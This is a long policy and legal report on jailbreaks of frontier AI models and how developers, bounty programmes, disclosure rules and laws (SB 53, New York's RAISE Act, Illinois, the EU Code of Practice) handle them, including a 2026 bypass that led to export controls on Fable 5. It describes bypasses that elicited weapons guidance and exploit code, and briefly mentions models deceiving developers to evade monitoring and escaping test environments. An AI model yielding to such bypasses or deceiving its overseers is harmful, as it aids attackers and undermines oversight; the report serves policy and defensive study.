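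After discovering the gap, Anthropic used an AI model to check every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations, all but 62 of them from the company's own staff or authorised testing. Employees read those 62 and found no clear misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but it changed its published rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and said that similar problems had become more likely. Few companies correct their published judgments in this way, though Anthropic did so only after the models had been in use for months.

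OpenAI's test is whether its safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. Before launching GPT-5.5, it made sure that the safeguards blocked the serious biology bypasses its testers had found. If one had remained unfixed, OpenAI would presumably have delayed the launch, but its framework doesn't commit it to doing so. The framework also doesn't specify how many hours of unsuccessful searching for bypasses are enough.

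Google's threshold describes the danger but not how well the safeguards must work. Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches its critical risk level and the company cannot reduce the risk, but Meta decides whether a bypass shows that it has failed to do so. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found no procedure connecting a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release, even though xAI's numerical approach should be the clearest to apply.

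One can reasonably argue against fixed numbers. Anthropic found detailed lists of required controls "overly rigid" for future models, and a company can meet a numerical target by choosing an easy test. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, favours pairing a measured danger with a measured defence. For example, a policy might say that if a model doubles novices' scores in a planning trial, its safeguards must withstand 500 hours of specialists' attempts to find a universal bypass. These numbers are invented, and 500 hours may be far too few or too many, but publishing such a rule would make it harder for a company to lower its standards unnoticed.

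### What happens after someone reports a bypass

Anthropic's bug bounty programme is open to approved participants who have signed a confidentiality agreement. They use special accounts, so Anthropic can record each attempt and study successful ones without reconstructing them from a description. The programme pays up to $45,000 for a new universal bypass and smaller amounts for narrower ones. An average of more than 100 people a month took part between May 2025 and February 2026.

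The company watches for signs that a bypass could sell for more elsewhere, which would give its finder a reason not to report it. When a report arrives, staff consider whether the method is already public, how many questions it works on, how good the answers are, and how much a fix would inconvenience ordinary users.

The usual way to fix a bypass is to retrain the classifier on the new method and test it again. A plan Anthropic published in 2024 also allowed staff to change the model's standing instructions as a stopgap until the fix was ready. After making major changes to its classifiers, Anthropic generally runs another bounty before deploying them.

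By February 2026 the company had fixed every bypass it knew of except the most recent, but it said they had taken "longer to remediate than we had hoped". Testing and deployment probably caused the delay, since retraining a classifier is quick. The company did not publish the repair times, which would have shown how long someone else who found the same bypass could have kept using it.

Participants can't fill that gap themselves, because they need the company's consent to disclose a bypass, even a repaired one. OpenAI's programme has similar terms, which cover all findings and communications. The public generally learns of these bypasses only if the company mentions them in a summary.

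### Complaints about disclosure

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that this system protects companies' reputations more than the public. Gleave runs FAR.AI, the research group behind the leaderboard of safeguards, and Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. They object that participants can't see the criteria companies use to grade submissions, and that companies have an incentive to call a bypass minor. Anyone who is rejected by a company's programme, or who refuses to sign, has no safe way to report a bypass involving chemical or biological weapons.

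Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, among leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting bypasses. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal bypass, with evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google excludes bypasses from its programme for reporting security flaws. It says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and directs users to the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, which gave them no way to describe a method and no guarantee of an answer. They also dispute Google's reason, because a developer can sometimes block a whole class of bypasses after seeing a few examples.

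The two say that Meta excludes bypasses as well, but the Future of Life Institute credits Meta with bounties that cover catastrophic risks. Meta may run separate programmes with different rules, but a researcher who has a dangerous bypass shouldn't have to work out whether it does.

Companies may leave warnings unanswered partly for legal reasons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a company that records a warning creates evidence that someone could later use against it in court, but they can't show that this explains any particular unanswered email.

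Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that full prompts and harmful answers should stay secret. But they want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed waiting period, and to warn governments and other affected developers immediately. Warning other developers is important because a bypass may work on several companies' models, and the current agreements leave it unclear whether someone who reports a bypass to one company may tell another.

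Anthropic already applies looser rules to cybersecurity bypasses. After the US government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting them that requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers inform other developers. The channel pays nothing and doesn't cover biology. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why the cybersecurity rules are looser, though Anthropic could answer that a leaked biological bypass might do more harm.

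In the longer term, they want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company and publish how long repairs take. Software security has had such a body since 1988. Gleave's group doesn't sell repairs, but it tests models for developers, so it has some stake in how such a system works. That is a reason to check the proposal's details, but the complaint about secret grading is valid regardless of the group's interests.

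### How outsiders grade the policies

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve published policies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve policies would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not only the result of impossible standards.

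Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that such policies are more useful for a company's own planning than for holding it to account. Their scores measure the presence of written commitments, and companies may do more or less than they have written.

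The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts graded safety frameworks in July 2026, using evidence gathered up to early June. Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The institute said the frameworks have "weak teeth" and criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause. It also asked OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

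Anthropic has argued publicly that if one company pauses, less careful rivals could end up leading AI development. It also says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Critics would point out that this doesn't commit it to pausing, but the argument about rivals has some force if other developers' models are nearly as capable and easier to bypass.

These grades are a poor guide to how well safeguards work. Google's framework earned nearly the same mark as OpenAI's, yet Google's model did far worse than OpenAI's on FAR.AI's leaderboard. A good policy makes a company's decisions easier to check, but it doesn't replace testing the model.

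### How to check a company's judgment

Anthropic could turn its forecast about public bypasses into a useful test by reporting each quarter how many days a universal biological bypass was available, including those found privately, and how long each repair took. If the total stayed at a few days a year, the company's claim that attackers can't rely on a bypass for months would look sound. If privately found bypasses regularly stayed open for weeks, the claim would depend mostly on nobody else finding them.

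Each developer could also state before its next launch what test result would delay it, such as a universal bypass found within a certain number of hours, and then publish what testers found. An outside reviewer with access to the unredacted evidence should check the launch decision. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, gained the power to request such a review in April 2026 but had not used that power for the August risk report. If reviewers at several companies agreed that the safeguards were sufficient, critics would have less reason to object that developers judge their own safeguards. A single well-documented case of a company launching despite missing its own standard would support that objection more than another set of low grades.

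## What a bypass means under the catastrophic-risk laws

In September 2025 California became the first US state to require the largest AI developers to publish a policy for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same definitions, and the European Union regulates many of the same companies under its AI Act. A developer doesn't break any of these laws merely because someone bypasses its model's safeguards, and the three states don't require it to report a bypass that has caused no harm. But a developer can face legal trouble if a bypass shows that it ignored its own policy or misdescribed its safeguards.

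### Which models SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws.

A model trained with less computing power than the law's threshold is not covered, even if it gives expert help with weapons and almost anyone can bypass its safeguards. The legislature noted in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the leading ones, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. California's Department of Technology has to recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definition. If attackers look for the least protected model that is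 good enough for their purpose, the threshold could matter more than the details of the law's wording.

### Applying the definition to a bypass

Suppose a biologist with an ordinary account gets past the safeguards on a covered model and obtains detailed instructions for making a biological weapon, which specialists confirm are accurate. The biologist reports the bypass to the developer and does nothing else with it.

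According to definitions reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a model, will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. If the incident involves a CBRN weapon, the model must have given "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing it.

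Since the definition concerns a risk, it can apply before any harm occurs. The biologist's conversation is evidence of how likely the disaster in the definition is, although it is not itself that disaster.

The developer would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. Leading developers have warned publicly that their models might help novices make weapons, and Anthropic expects that no safeguard will stop every bypass. Whether the risk is "material" is less clear, because the legislature set no minimum probability and the wording could support either side. Suppose the bypass adds a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill 100,000 people. The state's lawyers could point out that this amounts to one expected death a year, with a terrible worst case. The company's lawyers could answer that in 99,999 years out of 100,000 no such attack would happen.

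The required number of victims excludes most poisonings, and therefore probably most of the requests that led OpenAI to ban users who had asked about poisons and biological weapons. Serious injuries count as well as deaths, so an attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 45 would probably qualify. The harm must also come from a single incident, which makes the definition harder to meet for chemical weapons, because Anthropic expects a chemical attacker to need many smaller attacks. If a court treated ten attacks with 20 victims each as ten incidents, none would be large enough. A single release of a contagious pathogen could harm enough people to qualify.

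To "materially contribute," the model need not be the only cause of the deaths, but its help has to make a real difference. The dispute about uplift therefore matters in applying the law. The developer could cite the largest laboratory trial, which found no clear benefit for novices using models from mid-2025. The state could reply that the biologist's model is newer and that an attacker might be better trained than those novices. The specialists confirmed that the instructions were accurate, but they haven't established whether the model's help would make a real difference.

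The legislature didn't define "expert-level assistance" either. It could mean advice as good as an expert would give, or advice that lets someone do what otherwise only an expert could. In Amazon's trial of attack planning, specialists often rated the model's guidance on chemical weapons as expert-level, yet it didn't make people's plans materially better, so much of it would qualify under the first meaning but little under the second. The choice of meaning matters less because the help must also contribute materially to the disaster. A narrow bypass that yields one textbook fact wouldn't qualify under either meaning, but one that fills the only gap in a trained biologist's plan might qualify under both.

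### Information that is already public

The definition excludes risks from information the model outputs if that information is publicly accessible elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". Lawmakers added this exclusion late in the bill's passage, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

A paragraph that the model repeats from a textbook is clearly excluded, but a plan that it assembles from forty scientific papers is harder to classify. The developer could argue that every fact in the plan is public, so the risk comes from public information. The state could answer that no public source contains the plan, and that the legislature wrote "form" because arrangement matters. The state's argument fits the wording better. It is also consistent with the Government Accountability Office's covert tests on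 other subjects, in which chatbots added speed rather than new information.

Advice on a failed experiment would be even harder to exclude, because it is specific to one person's results and probably has no close public equivalent.

The public source must be something "other than a foundation model", the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. California's rule is stricter here than Meta's own policy, which is sensible because otherwise each developer could point to another's weak safeguards and none would be responsible.

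The biologist's result is good evidence of a catastrophic risk if the instructions go well beyond what public sources offer and would give real help with an attack on more than 50 people. If a competent search would have produced much the same document, the definition probably doesn't apply, even if the transcript looks alarming.

### Whether the law counts risk before or after safeguards

If risk were assessed under the law only by what a model could do without safeguards, a bypass would seldom change the result, because tests of the unprotected model should already include the dangerous answers. A serious bypass would raise the assessed risk if the law instead covered the risk that remains with safeguards running.

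SB 53 contains both kinds of language. The definition refers to the risk from a developer's actual deployment of a model, which would normally include the safeguards. But a developer's published policy must describe how it assesses whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", how it then applies safeguards, and how it reviews their adequacy before release. The most natural interpretation is that what a model can do without safeguards triggers the need to apply and review them, and the risk that remains with them in place informs the decision to release the model.

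Companies already work in this order under their own policies. California's law doesn't require them to publish both estimates, so a reader who sees a risk rated "low" may not know how much of that rating depends on the safeguards. New York and Illinois copied California's wording on these points, so their laws have the same ambiguity.

### Why the bypass is not a reportable incident

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds of incident, and the biologist's bypass does not fit any of them.

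| Kind of incident | Why the example falls outside it |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, alters them or steals them, causing death or injury | The biologist never had the weights, and no one suffered harm |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No harm occurred |
| The developer loses control of the model, causing death or injury | The model was answering a user, and no one suffered harm |
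| The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | A user got around the safeguards, and the model didn't deceive its developer |

Only deception by the model can be reportable without any harm. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that "actually result in harm", as one of several changes meant to address opposition.

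The result would be the same if the user were a terrorist and police stopped the attack before the weapon was released. It is unclear whether even an attack that injured 20 people would count. On a strict reading, a catastrophic risk has come about only if the harm passes the legal minimum, but a broader reading would include any harm from the same danger.

SB 53 also requires a developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm to have happened already, so a developer that discovers a user is about to release a weapon may have no duty under this rule to tell anyone. A court might try to avoid that outcome, since it would be strange for a law about catastrophes, and other laws might require a warning. Still, SB 53's reporting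 rules would not clearly have required OpenAI to tell the authorities about the users it banned.

The biologist could report the bypass directly, because the office has to provide a channel for the public. A researcher who gets no real answer from a developer, as happened to Barton-Cooper with xAI, can now write to the office. However, the form has to include the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and the office is required to review only reports from developers, so it may ignore those from the public.

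### Which duties apply instead

The duty most likely to matter is the developer's duty to follow its own published policy, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. If a developer promises in its framework to fix any universal biological bypass within seven days but takes three weeks, it has broken the law. If it promises only "appropriate" safeguards, the same delay is probably not a violation.

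A company therefore takes on more legal risk by making a precise promise than a vague one. SaferAI found that developers' policies were already full of vague terms, and SB 53 gives companies another reason to keep them. A commitment like Anthropic's to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones would be unusually easy to enforce if it appeared in a framework under this law. The company could still change the commitment, but a developer that materially alters its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

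The law also requires a transparency report before or at the launch of each new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. If the biologist found the bypass during testing before launch, an honest developer would probably mention it in the summary in general terms. The developer could withhold details to protect public safety, as long as it explained the redaction and kept the full version for five years. If the biologist found the bypass after launch, the next report might be months away. Retraining a separate classifier to block the bypass may not count as modifying the model, so the fix might not require a report either.

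Under a third duty, no developer of a covered model may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. The company would clearly violate this duty if, a week after its safety staff confirmed the biologist's report, it announced that nobody had bypassed its biological safeguards. If nobody at the company had read the report yet, the company could invoke an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Without the reasonableness requirement, a developer could protect itself by never reading the reports it receives.

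Anthropic published its "very low" risk rating without knowing that its classifiers were off for contractors' traffic. The exception would probably protect that rating if the company had good grounds to believe the classifiers were running. Repeating the rating after learning they were off would have been much riskier legally, and Anthropic published a correction. But the rule applies only to statements, so a company that has said nothing about its safeguards has little to correct when someone bypasses them.

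Staff who assess or manage these dangers are also protected from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection, so it probably would not cover an outside tester such as David Relman, who cannot name the company that hired him.

Under the final bill, the maximum civil penalty is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. Bad publicity from a violation would probably hurt a developer more than the fine.

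### How the other laws compare

The next table covers the main differences. In all three states, the "imminent danger" deadline applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident.

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | Risk before or after safeguards | Must safeguards withstand deliberate attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | Unclear, with duties that refer to both | No |
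| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger | As in California | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties a year later | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger | As in California | No |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Both | Yes, for companies that follow the Code, but with no fixed level |

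New York nearly enacted a law that could well have covered the biologist's bypass. As legislators first passed it in June 2025, the RAISE Act defined a "safety incident" to include one that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Willkie (2025). A confirmed universal bypass for biological weapons could well have met that definition even if no one had been harmed. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* also describes a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that ban, a court could have considered whether a model's safeguards were good enough, an issue California's law does not directly address.

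None of these provisions took effect. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that the governor signed a replacement text on March 27, 2026. The replacement, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so the biologist's bypass isn't reportable in New York either. The maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

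Two differences from California could still matter. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the frameworks that the two laws require identical, but New York's wording is slightly stricter. A developer there has to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while in California it has to describe how it "approaches" them. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules, including additional reporting requirements. The office could try to use that power to require confidential reports of serious bypasses without a new law. California's lawmakers removed a broader rule-making power for their attorney general, and the state's Office of Emergency Services can write rules only on accepting equivalent federal standards.

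Illinois went further by requiring independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as the first state AI law with such a requirement. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see unredacted documents and requires the auditor to assess the company's internal controls. The company then publishes the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

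In the example, an Illinois auditor could find that the developer had promised to fix bypasses within a week but took three. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. But an audit would make a broken promise much harder to hide. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and few developers are likely to write a separate safety policy for each state.

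### What the EU requires

The EU's rules apply to more models and more kinds of harm. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks that testing reveals, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, inspecting models or recalling them, powers that the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes.

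The Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply, but they may choose another because the Code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in full in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, addresses bypasses more directly than any of the American laws. A company that signs agrees to use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the chapter gives jailbreaking as an example of such pressure.

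The chapter doesn't define "sufficiently" as a number of hours or a success rate. But the company has to consider how it distributes the model, so a developer of open weights should plan for users who retrain them. The company also has to define tiers of ability and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for people bypassing the safeguards. Its report to the EU's AI Office has to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full ability. European regulators should therefore be able to see how much the company's conclusion depends on its safeguards, and they get the report without the redactions that the public version might have.

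The biologist's bypass probably isn't a serious incident in Europe either. The chapter's reporting deadlines depend on harm. Companies have ten days to report a death, for example, and 15 to report serious damage to someone's health. The five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach probably doesn't apply, because the chapter's examples are theft of a model's weights and cyberattacks. The law firm Latham & Watkins complains in *EU AI Act* that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear, so some companies may interpret them differently.

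However, a company has a separate duty to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case that the risk is acceptable. The chapter lists near misses as one example. The company also has to reassess its framework if its safeguards have become materially less effective. A universal biological bypass that still worked would probably meet those tests. The company would then have to revise its report within a reasonable time and give the AI Office access to it within five business days of confirming the revision. If it could no longer call the risk acceptable, it would have to take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model.

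So the same bypass can go unreported in California but lead to a report in the EU. The European duty still depends on whether the company judges the bypass to be serious, and a developer that called it minor would have no reason to update anything. But the AI Office can ask about that judgment, and the company would have to defend it.

The Code also gives some outside testers more freedom than the developers' reward programmes do. A company that signs has to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its best models, unless it can show that a model is no riskier than one already judged safe. It may not retaliate against them for publishing, or delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. Publishing a working bypass of the safeguards on biological weapons information would surely be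 such a case. The company would have less reason to hold back a general statement that testers found a bypass and that the company took three weeks to fix it.

### Too narrow or too burdensome

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California's law demands too little. Under SB 53, the group says, a company could announce that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new policy. The group expects that, without outside verification, the state will enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

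The legislature's own analysts agreed that the bill lacked standards, writing that it "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. Illinois has since adopted the audits the group wanted. But the group had presented the RAISE Act as the better model because it required reasonable safety measures, and New York removed that requirement four months later.

Others think even these laws go too far. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. The Trump administration wants a federal law to override state rules it considers onerous. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued against the RAISE Act, and in 2024 Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein called for federal law to displace all state regulation of AI. According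 to a reply in Lawfare, such critics accept the need for targeted rules on catastrophic AI risk but then oppose each actual bill.

The burden on the largest companies is probably modest, because most of them already published safety policies and system cards. Anthropic supported SB 53, and the Daily Herald reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill. Critics who consider the laws too weak can fairly take that support as a sign of how little the laws demand. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that the most demanding state proposals have failed, while those that resemble existing industry practice have become law.

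The complaint about burden has more substance in Europe. Latham & Watkins warns that the Code's requirements for compliance and audit structures may conflict with how companies already divide responsibility. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies and worried that the AI Act's computing threshold would soon cover hundreds of models. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one.

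*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes a middle position. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing a list of required filters into law, but a weaker one against reporting bypasses, since such reports would provide transparency about how safeguards perform.

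*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and then checks what they say. The report also recommends that California make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well but aren't all disinterested. By the report's own reasoning, the present definition is a weakness, because a state that hears about a safeguard's failure only after people have died is collecting its evidence too late.

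Requiring reports of every bypass would be a mistake, because researchers and users have published thousands and most expose no dangerous information. A narrower duty could cover any bypass that works on most questions about biological or chemical weapons, produces answers that specialists judge accurate, and keeps working for more than a few days. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a company could report a bypass there without giving attackers the details.

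### California's plans for mandatory standards

Governor Gavin Newsom proposed much stronger rules on November 18, 2026. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the recommendations, which a state agency prepared with four outside experts. The state would set baseline standards for every AI company, and independent testers would check models during training, at release and afterwards. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and have a verified way to shut down their models. In an emergency, the state could order a shutdown.

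Baseline standards would be the largest change for bypasses. A company now breaks California law if its safeguards fall short of its own promises. Under the proposal, falling short of the state's standard could also break the law, so vague promises would no longer protect the company. The state would then have to decide how much resistance to bypasses is enough, which no developer has convincingly specified. A standard set as a fixed number of hours could be out of date within months, and companies might prepare for the official test rather than for attackers.

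The announcement presents the plan mainly as a response to models that escaped test environments and to AI systems that might design their own successors. A person bypassing a biology filter is a different problem, and wider incident reporting would help with it only if lawmakers required reports of failures that have not yet caused harm.

Two laws that Newsom has signed could provide some of the necessary checkers. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The rest are recommendations, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will decide whether to act on them. The shutdown power may be the hardest to pass. A similar provision added to the controversy over SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and CSIS concluded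 after reviewing laws and bills up to June 2026 that the idea had lost support.

### What would settle the legal questions

California's attorney general, who enforces the state's law, could publish guidance with examples. One could be a plan that a model assembles from public facts, and another could be a single expert answer that completes a trained person's plan. The guidance wouldn't bind a court, but it would show developers how the attorney general interprets "expert-level assistance" and "substantially similar form". New York's new office could do the same before that state's law takes effect.

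The Office of Emergency Services has to begin publishing yearly summaries of critical safety incidents in January 2027. A summary with no biological or chemical incidents would be good news about harm, but readers couldn't tell from it whether there had been bypasses, because developers don't have to report them. To find out how much the reporting rules miss, the legislature could ask each large developer for a confidential count of the universal biological and chemical bypasses it learned of during the year, and how many days each one worked. The present definition would be leaving out little of importance if the companies reported a handful that they fixed within days, but dozens that stayed open for weeks would give lawmakers a strong reason to make such bypasses reportable before anyone uses one in an attack.

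## How governments have acted on reported bypasses

Only one reported bypass has taken a leading AI model off the market. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off both models for every customer. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on July 1.

The bypass concerned software flaws, not chemical or biological weapons. But export controls aren't limited to cybersecurity, so officials could also use them to respond to a biological bypass. They might learn of it informally, as they did in June, because the state laws don't require developers to report a bypass that has caused no harm.

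### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then got past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Accounts of what happened next differ. Ben Hayum, writing for the Center for a New American Security, says that researchers at several other companies had bypassed the model too, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. In a statement published that day, Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company understood that the government had received one potential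 bypass. If Hayum is right, Anthropic had some warning before the order, but how much is unclear from either account.

The directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. As CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, it did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed the directive. The firm describes it as the first known use of export-control powers for such a purpose.

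A bypass works as well for a citizen as for a foreigner, so nationality is a poor guide to who might misuse it. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable 5, including any who intended harm. So if the bypass was dangerous, much of the public's protection came from the company's inability to make that check.

On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later.

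### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic's best evidence that the bypass was minor is a comparison with weaker models. In its June 30 account, Anthropic says that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one. The eight included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7. The directive did not cover Kimi K2.7 because its developer, Moonshot AI, is a Chinese company. Anthropic was assessing its own product, although it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

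Anthropic's later account makes the bypass look slightly more serious than its first did. The June 12 account described only a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities and did not mention the exploit code. Anthropic's July list puts exploit development among the "high-risk dual use" activities that Fable 5 should block, whereas the safety margin of probably harmless requests overlaps mostly with a lower-risk category. By that list, the bypass seems to have gone beyond the margin in the case of the exploit code. Anthropic can still say that the attacker gained nothing new, but the safeguard failed to block an activity it was meant to block.

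The administration stressed the credibility of the partner that had reported the bypass. Officials also had other reasons to worry about the underlying technology. SecurityWeek reports that Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), told a hearing on June 11 that a Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An official said more cautiously that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The government has not given this as its reason for the directive, but anyone who had heard Warner would have seen Fable 5's safeguards as the main thing keeping a similar ability from the public.

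A few days of caution were defensible, because officials couldn't know at once whether a narrow bypass would lead to a broader one. Eighteen days are harder to justify on the evidence now public, because Anthropic had found by June 12 that GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, showed the same level of ability.

The two sides settled the matter with a new classifier, which blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, the government's testing centre, CAISI, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it was less alarmed than the Commerce Department, though it may still have wanted the known bypass blocked.

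Testers had also bypassed Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. According to CNAS, which cites the model's system card, the UK AI Security Institute developed a bypass for single exchanges within hours, and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works on its own. The US government also took part in the pre-launch testing. Anthropic released the model with that result on record, and nobody stopped it. Three days later, the model was stopped over the Amazon finding, a bypass that Anthropic considers minor. That finding may have been worse in some way that is not public, but developers can't tell from the two outcomes what kind of bypass the government will accept.

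### Two scales for judging a bypass

Both Anthropic and CNAS concluded that the government and the company had lacked a shared way to describe severity. Anthropic drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a cybersecurity bypass on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if an attacker needs expertise to separate good answers from bad ones. If it is zero, scoring stops and the bypass counts as informational.
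- **Breadth** is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same bypass works. One that exposes only a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill a person needs to turn the bypass into a working attack, once they know how to do it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the bypass. A public one gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

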